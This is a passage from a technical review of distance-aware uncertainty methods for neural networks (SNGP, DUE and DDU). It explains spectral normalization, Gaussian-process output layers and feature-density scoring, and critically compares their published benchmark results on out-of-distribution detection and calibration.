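A network can reach these limits. A block that multiplies one coordinate by 1.5 and another by 0.5 has α = 0.5. After 12 such blocks, an input that was 100 units from a training example along the second coordinate is only 0.024 units away. A Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 and that single training point would give the input a variance of 0.0006. For practical purposes this is feature collapse, and the theorem permits it. Trained networks may preserve distances better than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. Both versions of the theorem also allow α = 1, where the lower bound is zero and a block with g(x) = −x sends every input to the same point.

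The 2022 version adds the condition that inputs and features have the same number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues accept that strict preservation is impossible in networks that reduce the dimension, such as image classifiers, and also call it "likely undesirable".

They also consider the objection that Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of difference in meaning. They answer that bounds in terms of pixel distance imply bounds in terms of meaningful distance, with looser constants. If a shifted photograph is 100 times further from the original in pixels than in meaning, the upper constant for meaningful distance is 100 times larger. This guarantee is weak because it lets the network exaggerate irrelevant changes by that factor. If two different images have exactly the same meaning, no finite upper constant exists, because the lower bound in terms of pixel distance keeps their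 features apart.

### The normalization rule

After each training step, SNGP estimates the spectral norm λ̂ of every normalized weight matrix W with one round of power iteration and applies the rule

W ← c · W / λ̂ if λ̂ > c; otherwise leave W unchanged.

With c = 0.95 and an estimated norm of 3, the rule multiplies every weight by about 0.32. If g consists of one linear layer and a ReLU, α is at most c, apart from error in the estimated norm.

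Liu and colleagues describe the choice of c as a trade-off. A small value pushes each block towards the identity, which limits what the network can learn, while a large one loses the lower bound. They recommend trying several values and keeping the smallest that does not reduce accuracy. This needs no OOD data, an advantage over tuning DUQ's penalty on a stand-in dataset, but it puts accuracy ahead of preserving distances. For dense layers, values between 0.95 and 1 were small enough to satisfy the theorem, but the image network needed c = 6, where the theorem's guarantee does not apply. Liu and colleagues ask whether some other mechanism is at work.

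They also avoid DUQ's two-sided gradient penalty because, they argue, forcing the slope of x + g(x) to be 1 can drive g towards zero and leave a block that simply returns its input. DUQ penalizes the slope of the summed class scores rather than the slope of each block, so the argument does not apply to it directly.

### A Gaussian process as an output layer

To avoid the cost of an exact Gaussian process, SNGP uses random Fourier features, which turn the Gaussian process into a linear model. From the feature vector h it computes D new numbers,

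Φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b).

The entries of this W come from a standard normal distribution, those of b from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π, and training never changes them. To see why this works, take one row w of W and one offset b. A trigonometric identity gives

2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b) = cos(w·(h − h′)) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2b).

The last term averages to zero over b, and the term before it averages over w to the RBF kernel, exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). The dot product of Φ(h) and Φ(h′) is the mean of D such products, so it approximates the kernel.

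For distant points, where the kernel is practically zero, the typical error is 1/√D, or about 0.03 with the 1,024 features used in the image experiments. On a one-dimensional regression problem, Liu and colleagues found that the approximation followed the exact Gaussian process apart from some periodic ripples. With a fixed number of random features, however, the variance can shrink even far from the data as the training set grows.

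The logit for class k is the dot product of Φ with a trainable weight vector β_k, so the network trains with ordinary gradient descent. The Laplace approximation then treats β_k as normally distributed around its trained value, with a covariance matrix Σ_k that depends on the curvature of the loss:

Σ_k⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_ik (1 − p_ik) Φ_i Φ_iᵀ.

The sum runs over the training examples, I is the identity matrix and p_ik is the predicted probability of class k for example i. Each example reduces the variance for inputs with similar features. SNGP has to compute the sum only once, in the last pass through the training data.

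Because of the factor p(1 − p), the variance is higher among many clear examples than among the same number of ambiguous ones. If N training examples lie at the same point, the variance there is about 1/(1 + N·p(1 − p)). For 100 examples, this is 0.04 when p = 0.5 and 0.50 when p = 0.99. This is reasonable for a logit, which can vary widely while the probability stays near 1, but the variance is therefore not purely a measure of distance.

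With many classes, a separate matrix for each takes a lot of memory. For 1,000 classes and 1,024 features, the matrices contain about a billion numbers. In 2022, Liu and colleagues therefore used one shared matrix for large problems, with the highest class probability in place of p_ik. The resulting covariance appears to be a lower bound on the separate ones, although they call it an upper bound. The value of p(1 − p) is at least as large for the highest probability as for any other class, so the sum is at least as large as each separate sum, and its inverse is at most as large.

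To classify a new input, SNGP takes these steps:

1. Pass the input through the network once and compute Φ.
2. Compute the mean logit for each class, m_k = Φ·β_k.
3. Compute its variance, v_k = ΦᵀΣ_kΦ.
4. Convert means and variances into probabilities.

For the last step, the 2020 experiments drew ten random sets of logits from the normal distributions and averaged their softmax probabilities. This takes little compute because it doesn't require another pass through the network. The 2022 experiments instead divided each logit by √(1 + πv/8) before the softmax.

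The formula shows that increasing the variance alone may barely lower the confidence. With two classes, a logit of 3 and no variance, the confidence is 95 percent. A variance of 1 lowers it only to 93 percent, and it takes a variance of 100 to lower it to 62 percent, so the mean logit has to fall too. In an exact Gaussian process it does, because it depends on the correlations between the test input and the training points, which approach zero with distance. When the mean logits reach zero, the prediction is uniform, in line with the worst-case argument.

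The 2022 version also multiplies the kernel by an adjustable amplitude, which sets the scale of the variance. Liu and colleagues choose the amplitude by minimizing the logarithmic score on held-out familiar data. It affects calibration much as temperature scaling does, which divides all logits by one constant. It hardly affects OOD detection, because rescaling the variance leaves the ranking of inputs almost unchanged.

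### Results from 2020

Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer residual network on two datasets of points in the plane, one shaped like two moons and the other like two flat ovals. With the Gaussian process output alone, the uncertainty still largely followed the decision boundary. Adding spectral normalization made it low near the training points and high elsewhere, much like the uncertainty of an exact Gaussian process on the raw coordinates. These experiments favour the method, because Euclidean distance is meaningful in both datasets and the network's first layer increases the number of dimensions from 2 to 128.

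For images, they trained a Wide ResNet, a 28-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The OOD images were house numbers from SVHN or, as a harder test, images from the other CIFAR dataset. They measured detection with AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the method flags. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of OOD images in the mixture, so the values are not comparable with AUROCs. All results are averages over ten training runs. "Corrupted" refers to test images with added noise, blur, pixelation and similar damage.

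Trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 96.0% | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.91 |
| Normalization only | 96.0% | 0.025 | 0.178 | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.20 |
| Gaussian process only | 95.9% | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.58 |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.25 |
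| DUQ | 94.7% | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.973 | 0.854 | 8.68 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 96.6% | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.10 |

Trained on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-10 | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 79.8% | 0.085 | 0.239 | 0.882 | 0.745 | 5.20 |
| Normalization only | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.272 | 0.879 | 0.745 | 6.20 |
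| Gaussian process only | 79.2% | 0.064 | 0.166 | 0.876 | 0.746 | 6.82 |
| SNGP | 79.9% | 0.025 | 0.117 | 0.923 | 0.801 | 6.94 |
| DUQ | 78.5% | 0.119 | 0.281 | 0.878 | 0.732 | 6.51 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 80.2% | 0.021 | 0.138 | 0.888 | 0.780 | 42.06 |

The CIFAR-100 results match the theory. Neither change improves OOD detection on its own, but together they raise the AUPR by 0.041 on SVHN and 0.056 on CIFAR-10.

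On CIFAR-10 with SVHN, either change alone accounts for most of the improvement. The softmax network's 0.781 looks suspiciously low, though. One possible cause is the uncertainty score that Liu and colleagues used for every method,

u = K / (K + Σ_k exp(logit_k)).

This is the Dempster–Shafer score. It depends on the absolute size of the logits, whereas softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Adding the same constant to all the logits changes u but not the probabilities, so ordinary softmax training does not directly control u. The paper says that the score works better for distance-aware models, so the comparison may have put the softmax network at a disadvantage.

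Kotelevskii and colleagues could not get the original version of DUQ to train on CIFAR-100, but DUQ did train on it here. Its accuracy was 1.3 points below the softmax network's, and its calibration was the worst in the table.

### Results from 2022

For the extended paper, Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of network again, but used the highest softmax probability as the confidence score and measured detection by AUROC. They also replaced DUQ with a variant that combines DUQ's gradient penalty with the Gaussian process output.

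| Method | CIFAR-10: ECE | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100: ECE | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 0.028 | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.107 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Normalization only | 0.027 | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.111 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.017 | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.034 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| Gaussian process with gradient penalty | 0.027 | 0.939 | 0.900 | 0.112 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
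| SNGP | 0.017 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.030 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.011 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.041 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Ensemble of 10 SNGPs | 0.009 | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.028 | 0.838 | 0.819 |

Nearly all of the improvement here comes from the Gaussian process output. On its own, it reduced the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.107 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.799 to 0.835. Adding normalization brought the ECE to 0.030 and the AUROC to 0.846, but the AUROC varied by about 0.02 between training runs, so the gain of 0.011 could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10 with SVHN, the Gaussian process scored slightly higher without normalization. Normalization without the Gaussian process had no clear effect anywhere in the table.

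The new detection measure cannot fully explain the change since 2020, because the calibration results also changed. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images in 2020, the Gaussian process alone had an ECE of 0.175, and adding normalization cut it to 0.090. In 2022 the two ECEs were almost equal, at 0.100 without normalization and 0.099 with it. The adjustable amplitude may be the reason, since it corrects the scale of the variance on held-out data and could therefore make up for the lack of normalization. Liu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

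The variant with the gradient penalty allows a comparison of constraints with the same type of output layer, which the evidence on DUQ lacks. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, the gradient penalty lowered the AUROC from 0.835 with no constraint to 0.777, while spectral normalization raised it to 0.846. The variant with the penalty was also no better calibrated than the softmax network, although a Gaussian process output usually improves calibration, so the problem may be how the penalty and the output layer were combined.

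The choice of score mattered more than normalization did. With the Dempster–Shafer score, the 2022 paper reports an AUROC of 0.984 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while no single model exceeded 0.964 with the softmax score.

Normalization did better on two other tasks. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the softmax network had an ECE of 0.032. The Gaussian process alone reduced this to 0.017, and adding normalization reduced it to 0.013, with a spread between runs of about 0.001. Normalization without the Gaussian process raised the ECE from the softmax network's 0.032 to 0.079. There were no OOD tests on ImageNet.

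The other task was to identify bacteria from DNA sequences. Liu and colleagues trained on 10 classes of bacteria and tested on 60 discovered later, as would happen in real use. The AUROC was 0.640 for the softmax network, 0.658 with normalization only, 0.654 with the Gaussian process only and 0.672 with both. The two changes contributed about equally, and their effects were additive. Normalization also improved calibration more than the Gaussian process did. This is the paper's best evidence that normalization is useful on its own, although an AUROC of 0.672 is too low for a reliable detector.

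Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images, also influences which differences the features preserve. With AugMix augmentation, the Gaussian process without spectral normalization reached an AUROC of 0.978 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and SNGP reached 0.976. Augmentation thus improved detection even without this constraint. It requires knowing which alterations leave the meaning intact, and this is easy for photographs but hard for DNA.

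### Compared with ensembles

SNGP's clearest advantage over ensembles is speed. In the 2020 measurements, it took 6 to 7 milliseconds per image, compared with about 40 for an ensemble of ten networks. It was 60 percent slower than a single softmax network on CIFAR-10 and 33 percent slower on CIFAR-100.

SNGP does better than a deep ensemble on some measures and worse on others. Gillis and Trappenberg write that it matches a deep ensemble in calibration and OOD detection, and they rank it among the strongest single-model methods. The 2020 tables broadly support this. In the 2022 experiments, SNGP was better at detecting house numbers, but the ensemble was better at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The ensemble's AUROCs on that task were 0.914 and 0.814, compared with SNGP's 0.902 and 0.798. The ensemble was also more accurate, by 2.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on ImageNet.

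SNGP and ensembling address different sources of error. SNGP changes how each network behaves far from the data but, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, shares DUQ's inability to represent several explanations of the same data. An ensemble of ten SNGPs had the highest AUROCs in the 2022 table except on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where a single SNGP did slightly better. The Gaussian process again accounts for most of the gain. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble with the Gaussian process but without spectral normalization had AUROCs of 0.970 against SVHN and 0.920 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.967 and 0.920 for the SNGP ensemble.

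### Predicting quantities instead of classes

Unlike DUQ, SNGP extends easily to regression, and later work has used it that way. (Its authors also applied it to the language model BERT.) With a squared-error loss, the factor p(1 − p) disappears from the covariance formula, as Liu and colleagues show, which leaves

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σ_i Φ_i Φ_iᵀ.

In regression, once the features are fixed, the variance depends only on where the training examples lie in feature space. A hundred examples at the same point reduce the variance there to about 0.01, whatever their target values. The variance is therefore a purer measure of distance in regression than in classification.

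*Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (2024) builds on SNGP to predict trajectories. It lists five settings that an ordinary network doesn't have: the limit on the spectral norm, the number of power iterations, the number of random features, the length scale and the prior for the output weights. Liu and colleagues found that most settings could stay at their defaults and recommended tuning only the spectral norm limit and the kernel amplitude for a new dataset.

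*Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) applies SNGP to forecasting the condition of machinery. Its model, PC-SNGP, replaces the dense output layer of a physics-constrained network with a Gaussian process. The kernel is exp(−γ‖h − h′‖²), where the adjustable γ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. At a feature distance of 1, the correlation is 0.61 for γ = 0.5 and 0.02 for γ = 4.

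PC-SNGP trains by minimizing the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution. For a target y, a predicted mean m and a variance v, this is, up to a constant,

(y − m)²/(2v) + ½ log v.

An error of 2 gives a loss of 2 when the variance is 1 and about 198 when it is 0.01, so the loss heavily penalizes overconfident errors on the training data. It can't penalize them in conditions that the machine has never been in, because there are no targets for those conditions. The variance in new conditions depends on γ and on whether the extractor has kept them apart from the old ones.

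## Deep kernels and feature densities: DUE and DDU

In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues followed DUQ with Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE). Like SNGP, it puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a spectrally normalized residual network, but with a different approximation. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), released the same year and published in 2023, is simpler. It keeps the ordinary softmax layer and, after training, estimates how common an input's features were in the training data. SNGP, DUE and DDU have similar feature extractors, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the output stage matters.

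### Inducing points

A deep kernel compares the features of two inputs instead of the inputs themselves. It has the form k(f(x), f(x′)), where f is a neural network and k is a standard kernel such as the RBF. Deep kernel learning trains the network together with the kernel's hyperparameters, such as its length scale.

DUE summarizes the n training examples with m inducing points, so its computation grows with m²n instead of the n³ of an exact Gaussian process. The inducing points are artificial feature vectors, each with a learned mean and variance for the function's value there. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 10 inducing points, m²n is 5 million and n³ is 125 trillion.

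Suppose there is a single inducing point, the function's value there has variance s, and the kernel has a length scale and amplitude of 1. At distance d from the inducing point, the variance is

1 − (1 − s)·exp(−d²).

With s = 0.1, the variance is 0.1 at the inducing point and 0.98 at distance 2. More training data near the inducing point can reduce s, but the variance at distance 2 is 0.98 even with s = 0.

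DUE initialises its inducing points and length scale from the feature vectors of 1,000 random training examples. It groups these vectors into m clusters, puts an inducing point at the centre of each and sets the length scale to the average distance between the vectors. Training then adjusts the inducing points and the network together. To classify an input, DUE draws 32 sets of logits from the Gaussian process and averages their softmax probabilities. It uses the entropy of this average, −Σ p log p, as the uncertainty.

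Ten inducing points were enough for DUE on CIFAR-10, since accuracy was still about 95.5 percent with 1,000. This is probably because training gathers the features of each class into a cluster, which one point can describe well. DUE with ten points is therefore fairly similar to DUQ with its ten centroids.

### Random features and a million training points

SNGP represents every input with the same D random features, so a training example in one region also provides some information about inputs far away. Using inducing points avoids this weakness.

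In regression, SNGP's variance is ΦᵀΣΦ, with Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ. Each Φ has a length of about 1. In the idealized case where the N training examples spread evenly over all D dimensions, the sum is N/D times the identity matrix, so the variance is

1/(1 + N/D)

for every input, however far it is from the data. With 1,024 random features, this is 0.51 for 1,000 training examples and 0.001 for a million. Real training data spread less evenly, so the variance shrinks faster in some directions than in others. It still approaches zero in every direction that the data cover at all.

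Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a regression problem with one input and a gap in the training data. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's uncertainty was high in the gap. With a million points from the same distribution, it was about the same there as among the data. DUE's uncertainty in the gap was similar for both training set sizes.

The problem is probably milder in classification, where each example is weighted by p(1 − p). If a network assigns 99 percent to the correct class of every CIFAR-10 training image, the 50,000 images count as about 495. The idealized variance is then 0.67, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs should still be distinguishable. Increasing the number of random features along with the data would also help, but it would require more computation.

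### Why the training objective can reward collapse

Deep kernel learning usually trains the network by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability that the Gaussian process gives to the training targets y before it has seen them. Up to a constant, its logarithm is

−½ log|K + σₙ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y,

where K contains the covariances between all pairs of training points and σₙ² is the variance of the noise. The second term measures how well the model fits the data. The first is a penalty on complexity, because the determinant is large when the function can vary independently at each training point and small when its values are strongly correlated.

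For two training points with correlation ρ and no noise, the determinant is 1 − ρ². It is 1 when the points are far apart in feature space and 0.02 when ρ = 0.99, and this decrease adds about 2 to the log-likelihood. An ordinary kernel can increase correlations only through a few settings that affect all points at once, but a neural network can move the features of individual points closer together.

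Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, proved that for any kernel with an adjustable amplitude σ_f², the data-fit term equals −N/2 at the optimum. They concluded that the choice of network then depends mostly on the determinant, and that a flexible network will therefore correlate all the training points, even those that have little to do with each other. In a regression problem with 200 points, the data-fit term settled near the predicted −100 in all five training runs. The fitted curve was jagged and more erratic outside the data than that of the same network trained on squared error, and the correlations were close to 1 everywhere.

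Van Amersfoort and colleagues connect this to feature collapse. If the network can bring two training points arbitrarily close together and the estimated noise can go to zero, the determinant goes to zero and the log-likelihood grows without limit.

The inventors of deep kernel learning have since disputed the argument. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, point out that the best amplitude depends on the network and on the targets. Substituting it into the complexity penalty gives, without noise,

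(N/2)·log(yᵀK̂⁻¹y / N) + ½ log|K̂|,

where K̂ is the matrix K for an amplitude of 1. The first term depends on the targets, so it measures data fit again. They add that if the determinant really dominated, ordinary Gaussian processes would always learn enormous length scales and fit nearly straight lines, which they don't.

In the two-point example, if both targets are 1, the whole expression is ½ log((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)). It is 0 when the points are uncorrelated and −2.65 when ρ = 0.99. Training minimizes this expression, so it favors merging the points. If the targets are 1 and −1, the sign is reversed, and the expression is 2.65 at the same correlation. Wilson and colleagues are therefore right that the determinant does not act alone, since the objective penalizes merging points with different targets, but it still rewards collapse within a group of points with similar targets.

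The objective does not include OOD inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that it pushes faraway points onto the features of training points, but their proof covers only training points, and only for regression, while the image experiments are in classification. Their claim about faraway points is plausible, because a network that maps all shoes to nearly the same features has to ignore most of the differences between shoes, and an unfamiliar object that differs from a shoe only in those respects will be mapped to nearly the same features. However, a softmax classifier can ignore those differences too.

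A bi-Lipschitz constraint is one of several possible remedies. Ober and colleagues found that training on small random batches reduced the overfitting and that treating the network's weights as uncertain too could prevent it. Wilson and colleagues mention weight decay, a modified likelihood, and training the network first and then freezing it.

### The stretch in batch normalization

Liu and colleagues had applied spectral normalization only to the convolutions in SNGP's image network. Such networks also contain batch-normalization layers, which subtract each feature's mean, divide by its standard deviation and multiply by a learned scale γ. The Lipschitz constant of a batch-normalization layer is the largest ratio of |γ| to standard deviation among its features. For example, a feature with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a scale of 0.6 gives a constant of at least 12.

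Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured these constants in 15 ordinary Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The constants reached about 12, and 95 percent of the values for individual features were above 1. We can therefore infer little about the whole network from a limit on the convolutions alone. Batch normalization can also cancel that limit. If spectral normalization divides a convolution's weights by 3, the standard deviation of the output falls by the same factor, and a batch-normalization layer directly after it scales the output back up.

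DUE therefore also limits the batch-normalization layers by reducing γ wherever their Lipschitz constant is too large. This gives the whole network a finite upper bound but no useful lower bound. The lower bound for residual networks requires each block's correction to have a Lipschitz constant below 1. DUE's coefficient on CIFAR-10 was 3, the smallest value that kept accuracy high, so two convolutions in a residual block can by themselves give the correction a constant of 9. As with SNGP's coefficient of 6, any protection against collapse in the image experiments depends on how the networks behave in practice.

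### DUE on images

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the constraint with two earlier deep kernel methods on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data. SV-DKL restricts its inducing points to a grid, while GPDNN lets them move freely. GPDNN becomes DUE when it uses the constrained extractor and the new training procedure. Without the constraint, SV-DKL had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, and GPDNN had 0.876. With it, they had AUROCs of 0.959 and 0.958, respectively.

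These figures are weaker evidence for the constraint than they appear, because the networks also differed. The unconstrained models used VGG-19, an older design without residual connections, and the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet. Accuracy was also higher for the constrained models, at about 95.7 percent compared with 93.6. The DDU experiments show that architecture alone can make a large difference. With plain softmax and no normalization, a Wide ResNet had an AUROC of 0.944 on the same task, while VGG-16, which is similar to VGG-19, had only 0.858. GPDNN's 0.876 may therefore be roughly what one should expect from a VGG network. Since SV-DKL and GPDNN used the same unconstrained architecture, the lack of a constraint can't be the only reason SV-DKL did so badly.

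The second comparison is fairer because every method used a Wide ResNet.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 96.2% | 0.932 | 1 |
| DUQ | 94.9% | 0.940 | 3.5 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 1 |
| SV-DKL with constraint | 95.7% | 0.959 | 2 |
| DUE | 95.6% | 0.958 | 1 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 96.6% | 0.967 | 5 |

DUE improves on softmax by 0.026 and comes close to the ensemble, but loses 0.6 points of accuracy. One pass through the training data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for the softmax network.

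Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute DUE's advantage over SNGP to the inducing points. That may be so, but DUE also normalizes the batch-normalization layers, and the standard errors of about 0.005 over five runs are not small compared with the difference of 0.018. Liu and colleagues later reported 0.960 for SNGP on the same pair of datasets, though with a different uncertainty score. The table also doesn't include a Wide ResNet with inducing points but without spectral normalization, so it doesn't isolate the constraint's contribution.

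### Deferring treatment decisions

The same paper also tests DUE on a medical regression task, using data on about 750 individuals from the Infant Health and Development Program. The model predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment, and the difference is the estimated effect of the treatment. This works only if the data include both treated and untreated people similar to that person. Where one group is missing, the model's uncertainty should be high and the decision should go to an expert.

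The researchers deferred 10 percent of the cases in the original data and 50 percent in a harder version, where the test population differs from the training population. They compared deferring the most uncertain cases with deferring cases at random. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the remaining cases, averaged over 1,000 trials.

| Method | Original data: random | Original data: by uncertainty | Shifted data: random | Shifted data: by uncertainty |
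|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| Network with random dropout | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

DUE has the lowest error in every column. To judge the uncertainty estimates separately from accuracy, we can compare how much the error falls when uncertainty is used instead of chance. On the original data, it falls by 47 percent for DUE and by about a third for both the ensemble and the dropout network, which predicts repeatedly with random units switched off. On the shifted data, it falls by 36 percent for DUE, 32 percent for the ensemble and 45 percent for the dropout network. DUE's lead on the shifted data therefore comes at least partly from better predictions.

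The network here was small, and its coefficient was 0.95, low enough for the theorem about residual blocks to apply. Even so, three blocks could shrink a distance by a factor of up to 8,000. Again, there was no unconstrained version of DUE for comparison.

### A descendant with thousands of outputs

*Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does include that comparison, though for different tasks. It builds on DUE to predict many related quantities at once, such as the temperature at thousands of places. Each output has its own learned vector. A spectrally normalized residual network maps each pair of vector and input to a point in feature space, and a single Gaussian process with inducing points covers all the pairs. Two outputs are strongly correlated if the network maps them close together.

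Jiang and colleagues trained the model with and without spectral normalization, and also without a network. They measured negative log-likelihood on test data, which penalizes confident errors; lower is better.

| Data | No network | Unconstrained network | Spectrally normalized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain signals (EEG) | 1.15 | 4.11 | 0.81 |
| Robot arm | −0.34 | 0.11 | −0.49 |
| Air temperature, random gaps | −1.55 | −1.40 | −1.56 |
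| Air temperature, missing blocks | −1.47 | −0.90 | −1.50 |
| Sea temperature, new places | −0.42 | −0.40 | −0.44 |

Normalization helped on every dataset, and in four of the five cases the unconstrained network was clearly worse than using no network. This agrees with the overfitting that Ober and colleagues described. The results without normalization also varied a lot over the ten runs. For the missing blocks, the standard deviation was 0.85 without normalization and 0.03 with it, so some runs without it probably failed badly while others went well.

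The best limit on the spectral norm was 1 for the robot arm but only 0.005 for the EEG data. For a network of five residual layers, a limit of 0.005 guarantees that distances grow or shrink by less than 3 percent. This is a much tighter bi-Lipschitz bound than any in the image experiments, but it severely limits what the network can learn. On the EEG data, the normalized network's advantage over using no network was within the spread between runs.

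These experiments test prediction, not the detection of inputs from a different source. The gain on the air temperatures was larger for missing blocks than for random gaps, as expected if the constraint helps most away from the data. This is weak evidence because the results varied between runs.

### One Gaussian per class: DDU

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* starts from the question of whether a well-behaved feature extractor makes special output layers unnecessary. DDU trains a residual network with spectral normalization and an ordinary softmax layer, and then takes these steps:

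1. Pass the training set through the network once and collect the feature vectors.
2. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c of its feature vectors, and the share π_c of training examples that belong to it.
3. For a new input with features z, compute the density q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), where N is the density of a normal distribution.
4. If the density is below a threshold, treat the input as OOD. Otherwise, use the softmax prediction, and take its entropy as a measure of ambiguity.

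One can set the threshold from the densities of the training data, without any OOD examples. The 2026 software library *probly* includes DDU in essentially this form.

Using the covariance matrix makes the density less vulnerable to feature collapse, because the Gaussian fit undoes any stretching or shrinking that is the same everywhere. In the earlier example, the extractor multiplied the second coordinate by 0.01, so a Gaussian process assigned low uncertainty to an input 10 units from the training data. If a class varies with a standard deviation of 1 along that coordinate, its features have a standard deviation of 0.01. An input 10 units from the class mean along that coordinate is therefore still 10 standard deviations away, and its density is very low. The fit can't help if the extractor discards a coordinate or shrinks unfamiliar inputs more than familiar ones.

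However, the covariance matrices need enough data to be invertible. A Wide ResNet has 640 features, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so the matrices have no inverse and the density requires some numerical adjustment. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, which avoids this problem.

### Separating ambiguity from unfamiliarity

DDU uses the feature density to measure epistemic uncertainty and the softmax entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The paper argues that neither can measure both. A mixture of Gaussians can fit the features well without giving calibrated class probabilities, and a well-calibrated softmax layer does not estimate how common an input is.

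Softmax entropy can even be lower on an unfamiliar input than on a familiar one, which is the wrong order for detecting unfamiliar inputs. For example, suppose two networks are choosing between two classes. On an unfamiliar input, one network gives class 1 a probability of 100 percent and the other gives class 2 a probability of 100 percent. On a familiar but ambiguous input, both networks give each class 50 percent. The average prediction is 50 percent per class for both inputs, but each network's entropy is zero on the unfamiliar input and at its maximum on the ambiguous one. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* proves more generally that if an ensemble's members disagree more about one input than about another, and the entropy of their average prediction is the same for both, at least one member has lower entropy on the first input.

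Standard benchmarks rarely reveal this problem because they contain few ambiguous images. The researchers therefore generated handwritten digits that lie between two classes by mixing the internal codes of two digits in a generative model. They combined 60,000 of these with 60,000 ordinary MNIST digits to make Dirty-MNIST. For OOD data, they used images of clothes from FashionMNIST.

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
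|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy separated digits from clothes about equally poorly in all three networks, because it was high for ambiguous digits as well as for many clothes. In the ResNet, the feature density separated them almost perfectly. It did not distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones, and it shouldn't, since both were common in training. When the researchers enlarged the training set, the density rose and the entropy stayed about the same, as they should if density is to measure missing data and entropy is to measure ambiguity.

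The distinction is useful in active learning, where a model selects the examples a person should label next. From a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, DDU reached 70 percent accuracy with 240 labelled examples. A network that selected by softmax entropy never exceeded about 50 percent, because it kept selecting digits that remained ambiguous even when labelled. An ensemble of three networks that selected by the disagreement between its members also did well, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty does not require a bi-Lipschitz extractor. DDU trained about three times faster than the ensemble.

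The digit experiment doesn't show which feature of the ResNet was responsible for the result, because the three networks differ in depth and design as well as in residual connections and normalization.

### Residual connections or normalization?

The researchers also trained a Wide ResNet and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without spectral normalization (SN). The columns show the mean AUROC over 25 runs for each pair of training and OOD datasets. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs of 200 kinds of object.

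| Network and score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| Wide ResNet, density | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.875 | 0.781 |
| Wide ResNet with SN, entropy | 0.941 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.854 | 0.826 |
| Wide ResNet with SN, density (DDU) | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
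| Five Wide ResNets, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |
| VGG-16, entropy | 0.858 | 0.825 | 0.831 | 0.767 | 0.764 |
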